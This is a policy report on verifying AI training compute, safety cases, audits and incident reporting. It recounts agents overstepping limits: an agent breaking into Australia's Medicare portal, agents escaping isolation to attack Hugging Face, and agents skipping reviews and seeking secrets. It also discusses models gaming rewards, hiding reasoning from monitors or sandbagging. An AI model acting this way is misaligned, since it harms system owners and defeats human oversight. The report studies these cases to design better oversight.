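Network traffic provides separate evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) focuses on the link between a data centre and the outside world, because watching one link is simpler than watching every chip. A record of that traffic could help show whether the data the site received and the answers it sent fit the work it declared.

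### Re-running part of a training run

To confirm that declared work really took place, a verifier can repeat some of it. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking how scientists trained a model, works roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and other settings, at the start of each short segment. It also records which data the segment used and what the parameters were at the end.
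2. It computes a hash of each checkpoint, combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and publishes that one. Any later change to a checkpoint would change the final hash.
3. The verifier chooses segments at random, and the developer supplies their checkpoints and data.
4. The verifier checks these against the published hash, re-runs the segments and compares the results.

Spot checks are much better at catching a largely invented training run than a short addition to a real one. Re-running 30 of 1,000 segments takes about 3% of the original computing. If the developer faked 10% of the segments, the chance that all 30 checks miss is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If it faked only one, the checks would miss it 97% of the time. Even one faked segment matters, because a segment of a 10²⁶-FLOP run is 10²³ FLOP, thousands of times the compute that *Deep Ignorance* used for fine-tuning to try to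 restore dangerous knowledge.

A verifier who reruns an honestly reported computation may get a slightly different result. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that GPUs round their results and may add numbers in different orders. With rounding to three significant figures, for example, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 if the chip adds from left to right, but 1,010 if it adds the two fours first. The verifier has to tolerate some difference, and a cheat can try to keep false results within that tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact output of language models on four Nvidia GPU types, which would let verifiers require an exact match for inference on those chips. Verifying training the same way would need this precision over many consecutive updates.

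Other methods examine the training data. A model temporarily fits recent training examples unusually well, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, used this to help determine whether a particular example was among them. In experiments, their methods caught every published attack on an earlier scheme for proving that a training run had happened. Cryptographic proofs could offer stronger guarantees, but *OVIG* (2026) describes them as still too computationally demanding for routine training of large models, and *Training Witnesses* (2026) notes that some work only for tiny models.

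All of these checks start from a run that the developer has declared. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to find undeclared runs. Chips would occasionally log a snapshot of the parameters they were working on, and the developer would have to produce a training record that leads to each snapshot. A hidden run would leave snapshots that match no declared record. This works only if the verifier knows about the chips and the operator cannot alter the logs.

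### Small sites and reinforcement learning

Large training runs used to need thousands of chips in one place, because the chips exchanged data constantly. Newer methods let copies of a model train separately and synchronise less, often by as much as a factor of 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a developer who spreads training over sites too small to have to be reported. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100 chips, the limit in the strictest proposal, and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second. If a site is training a 70-billion-parameter model, sending the parameters at two bytes each takes about three hours. If each training step takes a minute, sending them after every step would make training almost 190 times slower, but sending them every 500 steps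 would add only about 37% to the time. With the less frequent schedule, about 70 of these sites could do 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The example ignores any loss in training quality from synchronising less often.

Power meters would not help much against such a developer, because a verifier can only install them at sites it knows about. Chip registers and location checks would matter more, but they would have to track small batches of chips, because 70 sites with 16 chips each need only 1,120 chips in total.

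Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference, because the model generates attempts during training and that work may look like ordinary use. Generating them takes about a quarter of the computing if the model learns from every token, and about 77% if it learns from only one token in ten. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules. A limit on total computing would avoid the need for that boundary, but it would also restrict ordinary use of AI, and the verifier would have to account for nearly every operation.

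### What governments are asking for

In the United States, demand for verification has centred on the location of chips, because of smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

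The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, argued in March that the bill's requirements were untested and might be unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). But in December Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, and that requirement makes it hard to argue that location checks are unworkable. Knowing a diverted chip's location would not let the government switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter system in which advanced chips must verify a licence before they can connect.

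Britain's plans are less specific. In a speech on 12 October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country could in future use its experience of testing models and designing semiconductors to develop AI verification, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

International agreements would need the most demanding checks. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence". Under a treaty limiting training, each side would need to be satisfied that the other was not cheating, and a state could put far more money and expertise into evasion than a smuggler could.

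### Objections and replies

Opponents of verification worry about surveillance. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* replies that location tools need not monitor what users do. That is true of timing a signal, which reveals only a distance. But an industry association objects in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that one version of the act also raised the possibility of verifying workloads. The worry about surveillance is stronger for workload verification. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from AI hardware to recover models' designs and parameters, and to reconstruct users' text.

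Less detailed measurements should reduce that risk. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier performed almost as well with only one in every 256 of its readings, and the simulated facility meter needed far fewer readings. A treaty could specify the slowest meter that still works and require the raw recordings to stay at the site.

Re-running training puts trade secrets at greater risk, since the verifier needs checkpoints and data. Both sides could agree on a secure computer to run the check on, much as in the double-blind evaluations at Google DeepMind. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that if AI progresses quickly, what inspectors learn may be obsolete within months or a couple of years. That may reassure a company worried about its training methods, but it probably won't reassure a state worried that a rival will copy a model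 with military uses.

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that, to evade location checks by tampering, the operator of a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument for using the checks against commercial smuggling, where they only have to make evasion expensive. It is a weaker argument for using them against a state that could develop one attack and repeat it on every chip.

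Cost is the weakest objection to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Checking workloads would cost more. Gargiulo and Kulp expect probes to need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Governments would also have to pay people to investigate alarms. BIS already struggles to enforce its rules with a small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters and accredited private auditors do much of the checking.

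## Standards, safety cases and audits

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires model evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", but two competent auditors could disagree about whether a particular test meets that standard. Before an auditor can pass or fail a developer, someone has to turn the phrase into a test procedure, specify the evidence it must produce, and decide what result counts as adequate.

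### From a legal phrase to a pass or fail

Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can choose whether to sign it. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, they can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

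The code defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). This definition is hard to apply because the forefront moves whenever someone publishes a better method, and that method becomes best practice once every developer has adopted it. An assessor can identify best practice by looking at what careful developers do, but to identify the forefront, the assessor also needs a record of which methods were available when the developer ran its tests.

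The table shows the steps from the Act's evaluation duty to a decision. The code does not set a specific procedure or pass mark for each test, so the rows for those two are invented.

| Stage | Content | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Evaluate the model with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art | Whether the developer ran any evaluation at all |
| Code | Make tests valid and reproducible, and match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage | Whether the developer considered such attackers and justified its set-up |
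| Test procedure (invented) | Make 30 attempts at a simulated network attack with the best public scaffold | The number of attempts, the scaffold and the version of the model |
| Evidence | Report the methods and results to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation | Whether the samples fit the reported results |
| Pass mark (invented) | The upper 95% limit on the success rate must be below 10% | Whether the model passes |

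If the model fails all 30 attempts, the upper limit on its success rate is 9.5%, which is below the 10% threshold, so it passes. If it is given only ten attempts and fails them all, the limit is 26% and it does not pass. An assessor can apply that rule without knowing anything about cybersecurity. Whoever sets the threshold has to make the hard judgment instead, and a risk model whose inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten will not help them much.

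The samples are a weak check on the results. Five random samples would include a cheating run 67% of the time if the model cheated in 20% of its runs, but only 23% of the time if it cheated in 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The code also requires developers to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

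In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. It draws partly on ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Certification to ISO 42001 can show that a company has procedures for handling AI risks and follows them, but not that a particular model is safe, because the standard sets no safety threshold for models.

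European standards bodies have concentrated on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. In 2023, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for such systems. They missed the April 2025 deadline and released a draft on quality management for public comment that October. The request did not cover general-purpose models, so the code serves in place of a standard for those models.

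### What American and British institutes recommend

The latest American guidance covers the period before release. On 16 October 2026, CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

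The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the main recommendations. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, and let it connect only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They should place decoys called "canaries" in the environment to raise an alarm if an agent touches them. They should also attack their own controls and monitors before relying on them, and have outside auditors assess them. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators designing controls should expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

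Some of these practices are much easier to audit than others. An auditor can test the list of approved addresses by trying to reach an address that isn't on it. But the guidance also advises organisations to start or resume a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. An auditor can confirm that the leaders signed a form, but has no criterion for judging whether they were right to sign it.

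Four days earlier, UK AISI had published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which argues that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development. A standard that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, for example. The institute sets out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent and plans to develop them with companies, so that they could later inform formal standards. It is not seeking to make any of them compulsory.

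*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British rules that voluntary guidance can't close. They include having no statutory powers to gain access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no power to stop a developer. Even if UK AISI wrote an excellent test procedure, it would still need each developer's permission to run it.

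Countries are at an early stage of developing common evaluation procedures. In July 2026, a network of institutes from ten jurisdictions, including the EU, the United States and Japan, completed its first best-practice guidance on evaluation, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared guidance could help institutes explain why they got different scores for the same model, which was a problem in the joint tests of Llama 3.1.

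### A short safety case

A checklist can miss what makes a particular system dangerous. A safety case requires the developer to explain why it believes the system is safe enough, in an argument that others can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers using them in decisions about both developing and releasing a system.

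In 2024, UK AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which are used to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. The example below is invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A criminal group with €1,500 to spend on computing cannot use model M to take over a small company's network without expert help |
| Argument | Testers have built a simulated network that is easier to attack than a real one. If M cannot take over the simulation, it cannot take over the real network |
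| Evidence | M failed all 30 attempts, each with a good scaffold and €50 of computing |
| Doubt that would defeat the claim | M might succeed if it had more computing for each attempt |

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the group could also afford 30 attempts, and repetition can make a rare success likely. Suppose the testers want to be 95% confident that the group's overall chance is below 10%. If the group can make k independent attempts, the number of consecutive failures the testers need is

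n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28k

For 30 attempts, that is about 850 failures, costing roughly €43,000. If testers spend only as much as the attacker, they learn rather little from a run of failures.

Even 850 failures would not resolve the doubt in the last row. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on agents' computing changes their measured capability. The criminals could spend their €1,500 on three attempts at €500 each, so the testers need to try €500 attempts too. One success would show that M can take over the simulation, and the argument would fail. If M kept failing, the developer could add those results to its evidence. More attempts would not help if M was failing on purpose, so the developer would need a separate argument to rule that out.

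The EU code requires something similar to a safety case, though it doesn't use that term. A developer's report to the AI Office must justify accepting the risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For model M, a fall in the price of computing would be one such condition.

Safety cases have failed in older industries. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who produced the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They missed the design faults behind the fire. An AI developer that wants to release a model has a similar reason to look for evidence that the model is safe, so a safety case is much more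 useful if someone with no stake in the release looks for reasons to doubt it.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a set of practices in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The practices cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. The Indian Express describes the proposal's three parts in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

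The alignment part is meant to stop training from rewarding bad behaviour. If a model gets a high score by exploiting a fault in a task, training makes it more likely to do so again. OpenAI therefore recommends checking the training tasks with AI agents and people, and penalising attempts to cheat. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that loses points for writing down a plan to cheat could learn to cheat without writing it down. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set a level at which they will stop.

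To test containment, OpenAI recommends first analysing the safety of the exercise, then having partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach. Monitoring should catch as much misbehaviour as possible, alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. Developers should keep transcripts in write-once storage so that neither an agent nor a careless employee can alter them.

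These practices are useful evidence for a safety case, but the developer still has to argue that they make a run safe. Two developers could both commit to stop a run at a set level of evaluation awareness but choose very different levels, so an assessor would need to know why the chosen level makes harm unlikely. Several practices can also fail at once. If a model learns to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, monitors may miss its misbehaviour, and the developer may conclude from the clean transcripts that its alignment training worked.

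OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts whether the plan would be enough, but thinks carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement on current practice.

By November OpenAI was putting part of it into effect. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It believes that frontier training should happen without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the sandboxes. An internal safety advisory group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but neither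 is independent of OpenAI.

### What an audit can establish

An outside auditor can check whether a company does what its safety case describes, but how sure the auditor can be depends on what they get to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers of an audit know how much confidence to place in its conclusions. The levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

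The practical difference is easiest to see with a single promise, such as keeping unalterable transcripts of training runs, as OpenAI advises. The rows below illustrate increasing depth and are not the paper's definitions of its levels.

| What the auditor does | What this can establish | How the conclusion could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the company's policy | The company has a rule about keeping transcripts | Staff may ignore it |
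| Interviews staff and inspects a random sample of runs | Staff followed the rule in those runs | Lapses may be rare, or the company may have tidied up before the visit |
| Monitors the storage system all year | The system kept every transcript it received | Someone may have run a model on other machines |
| Compares the transcripts with independent records of what the chips did | The company did not hide or invent runs | The methods for checking chip activity are still experimental |

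Sampling works well for common faults. If staff failed to keep transcripts for 2% of runs, a random sample of 50 runs would include at least one such run 64% of the time. But it would probably miss a single dangerous run that a company had deliberately hidden among thousands. A government could therefore accept a fairly shallow audit if it were worried only about sloppiness, but detecting deception would require what the last row describes, which depends on the same unfinished tools as a treaty on training.

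A depth label would also prevent a common misreading. A company can truthfully announce that an independent auditor found no problems even if the auditor read only its policies. Investors and officials would learn much more from the announcement if the company had to state how deep the audit went.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, companies hire their own auditors. Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. It has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored its auditor could be criticised for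 breaking a public promise, but it could not be fined under the accord.

Under the EU code, the developer also appoints its outside evaluators. But the AI Office has legal powers, so a developer that chose a lenient evaluator would risk a second, stricter evaluation and a fine.

California's AB 1405 would instead regulate the auditors. As introduced in 2025, the bill would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing the kinds of audit it covers. The agency would publish information about them, and the public could report misconduct. This could make auditors more accountable, but the bill would neither require developers to commission audits nor set the technical criteria for passing one, so it would need to work alongside a law and a standard that do.

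| | EU code | White House accord | California AB 1405 (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the outsider | Evaluate the model for systemic risks | Audit the company from outside | Carry out the audits the bill covers |
| Legal force | Voluntary code, backed by binding duties in the AI Act | None | Would bind auditors |
| Possible consequence | Investigation and fines for the developer | Public criticism of the company | Public reports of misconduct by the auditor |

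Pollution audits provide good evidence that the way auditors are appointed matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experimental group, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories reduced their pollution.

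The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone. Repeating the measurements may be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and expect a similar number, but two honest evaluators who use different scaffolds may disagree about the same model. A common test procedure would therefore help keep auditors honest, as well as specifying what to test. Assigning auditors at random would also be difficult while so few organisations can do the work. Paying them from a central fund seems more achievable, and METR already avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment for its evaluations.

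### Whether early standards freeze weak methods

Writing a procedure into a standard gives auditors something to check, but it can also keep a poor test in use. For example, METR's suite of long tasks was nearly saturated a month after METR expanded it, so a standard that named the suite would soon have relied on a test that could not distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 500-fold in the three years a formal standard might take to write. Companies would also have a reason to prepare for the official test and neglect risks it did not cover.

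A proposal that OpenAI made on 30 November shows how a convenient measure could become a poor standard. As News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports, the company wants the industry to agree on capability thresholds, and developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing them. It suggests defining the thresholds with perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

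perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better.

A model's perplexity depends on how its developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of e⁻²⁶⁰. If the first model's developer splits the passage into 130 tokens, its perplexity is e², or about 7.4. If the second model's developer splits it into 160, its perplexity is about 5.1. The lower perplexity makes the second model look better, though both predict the passage equally well. Averaging the log probability per character instead of per token would fix this problem, but developers would still need to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

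OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Under a standard that used only perplexity, a developer could therefore improve a model's reasoning a great deal without approaching the threshold. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

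The case for having standards anyway is that developers otherwise go on judging themselves. OpenAI itself argues for common rules, and wrote in September that standards "can create shared definitions of high-quality evidence" (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). It also cites the uneven spread of expertise between countries, a concern that has some independent support. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in verification and compliance. Officials in those countries could use a published procedure much sooner than they could develop their own.

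However, OpenAI wants to limit what the standards would do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that governments would decide whether to adopt them into law, and that OpenAI does not intend them as a system of licensing, compulsory pre-release testing or model approval. Companies may also write many of the standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which thezvi reports may be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. These companies know more than anyone about testing these models, but they would be setting the criteria for their own audits.

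Both worries are easier to address if a standard specifies the quality of the evidence but not which test to use. It could require enough attempts for a stated level of confidence, elicitation at least as strong as a plausible attacker's, an account of any cheating, and a retest when a better method appears. Those requirements would still have applied after models saturated METR's suite. But the assessor would have more to judge, including whether a new method is better, so a regulator that chose this kind of standard would need its own technical staff. A fixed test is easier to enforce and may still be right for something that changes slowly, such as whether a sandbox blocks connections to addresses outside an approved list.

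## Monitoring AI systems after release

A good safety case lists the conditions that would undermine it, but somebody has to notice when one occurs. Real use may also reveal rare failures that tests missed. To learn from these failures, governments need records of what went wrong and how much people use the systems involved.

An incident system has to provide:

- a definition that tells people which events to report
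- someone able to notice those events
- a duty to report them by a deadline
- the same fields in every report, so that officials can compare cases
- an investigator who can get evidence from both the developer and the victim
- a way for the findings to change the rules

### The Medicare case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

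OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

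| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past training and test runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
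| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

About two-thirds of the 83 days between the event and the email had passed when OpenAI recorded the breach. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward to 13 August, still eight weeks after the event. A reporting deadline therefore needs to be paired with a separate duty to look for incidents, because a developer that rarely checks its logs will seldom have anything to report.

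OpenAI took another 29 days to send the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating first, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A brief warning followed by a fuller report would deal with the problem that early reports are often incomplete or wrong.

The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency rated the incident "low" impact, and its security chief had not told the AI Safety Institute by the time a ministerial adviser texted to ask. A standard report with a field for "AI agent involved" could have gone to the institute automatically. It could also have recorded the model, the agent's instructions and permissions, the times of the event and its discovery, and the number of similar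 runs. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

Other countries also rely on reporting channels built for different purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and reporting duties mostly used channels from other regimes.

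### Would current rules have covered it?

The table compares the EU and Californian rules with the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government added a clause on AI agents to the bill in October 2026.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | Incidents that harm, or could harm, the operation or security of network and information systems |
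| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Operators of essential services and some of their suppliers |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full report |
| Near misses | No duty | No duty | Voluntary |

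The EU and California require the developer to report, and only the developer, OpenAI, knew about the Medicare breach. But the breach injured nobody and disrupted no vital service, so it would probably not have met either definition of a serious case. The EU code does cover serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, which must be reported within five days. If the Medicare breach had counted as one, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August.

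Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared the EU and Californian rules and found no provision for combining related incidents that are each too small to report. Several minor break-ins by one company's agents could point to a serious fault in how it trains or contains them, but a regulator who never receives the individual reports cannot see the pattern. They also found no provision for escalating an incident on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible.

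The UK bill has a broader definition of an incident and shorter deadlines. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament* explains that existing law covers only incidents that have an effect, while the bill would add incidents that could have one. However, its deadlines apply mainly to the victim, and Services Australia could not have reported a breach it had not noticed. Written evidence submitted to the UK Parliament notes that the bill leaves out the public sector, so a similar British agency might have had no duty to report.

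Narayan, the AI minister, promised on 12 October to strengthen the bill, including on the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans placed no obligation on AI developers and that the reporting requirement might apply only to operators of essential services (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had already recommended requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to the government, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

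The government proposed its amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that further regulations and a consultation will follow. Miller's *Cyber security* explains that the new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

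The clause could reach further than Polo feared. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that if an energy company used an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier and demand tests. She worries that these powers will slow British access to new models, and cites research that found 7% of model releases were late or unavailable in the UK compared with the US. That figure predates the clause, so it doesn't measure the effect of a reporting duty. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November.

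Near misses are the main gap in all three regimes. Miller's security company, HelmGuard, monitored its own agents and found that they had changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. These actions typically happened 50 to 100 steps into a task, where nobody would normally have looked. Miller has a commercial interest in monitoring, but near misses are more common than disasters, so they give regulators more data to learn from. Requiring a report for every skipped review would produce far too many. A regulator could require individual reports only when an agent gets past a security barrier, and ask for periodic totals of other near misses.

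### Why incident counts mislead

The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. If AI use grew by more than 55% in 2025, incidents per use fell. Researchers therefore can't tell from the count alone whether using AI became more dangerous.

Suppose two AI agents each cause 12 reported incidents in a year. Agent A carried out 1 million tasks and agent B 20 million.

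| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 12 | 12 |
| Tasks | 1 million | 20 million |
| Reported incidents per million tasks | 12 | 0.6 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 6 to 21 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Share of incidents the developer notices | 80% | 4% |
| Estimated true incidents per million tasks | 15 | 15 |

A regulator with only the counts would think the agents equally safe. With the number of tasks, A looks 20 times as dangerous. But if B's developer notices only 4% of its incidents, the two are equally dangerous after all. The calculation is

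true rate = reported incidents / (share noticed × number of tasks)

The share of incidents that a developer's monitors notice is the hardest of these to measure. A regulator could estimate it by planting harmless test incidents in the developer's records and counting how many the monitors find.

Ranking developers by the number of incidents they report would penalise those that search more thoroughly. Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations about its agents' activity by mid-October. This was far more than other developers had disclosed. OpenAI's agents may have misbehaved more often, but the company had also reviewed billions of training and test runs, and a more thorough search finds more incidents.

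A clean record after little use is weak evidence that a system is safe, and so is passing a few tests. After 10,000 tasks without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 300 incidents per million tasks. Regulators would also need separate rates for different kinds of use, because an agent that works for a day with access to company systems has many more chances to do harm than a chatbot that answers one question.

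### Tracing an agent to whoever runs it

The operator of a website under attack from an AI agent may see only an internet address belonging to a cloud company. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Identifiers, signed requests and logs could shorten such delays.

An identifier is a label that an agent attaches to each request to show which company or account runs it. Anyone could copy a plain label, so the request also needs a digital signature. An internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures already describes how to sign web traffic. For agents, it could work like this:

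1. The company creates a pair of linked keys. It publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. The company's gateway uses the secret key to sign each request an agent sends, including the destination, the time and a code for that run.
3. The website checks the signature with the public key and stores the code.
4. If something goes wrong, the website sends the code to the company, which finds the matching run in its logs.

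The gateway should hold the secret key, because an agent that controlled the key could leave requests unsigned or sign false ones. An agent that finds another route to the internet will still send unsigned traffic, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped their isolation. Signatures would not have helped much with the Medicare breach either. Services Australia could have used them to find out whom to call, but it did not know that anything had happened.

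| Method | What it helps establish | What it can reveal about users |
|---|---|---|
| Company identifier | Whom to contact | Little, unless the company has few customers |
| Account identifier | Which customer's agent was responsible | A person's visits to different websites, if the label stays the same |
| Signed request | That the request came from the holder of the key | Proof that a customer's agent visited a site at a given time, if the signature covers an account code |
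| Activity log | What the agent did at each step, and on whose instructions | Prompts, files and private messages |

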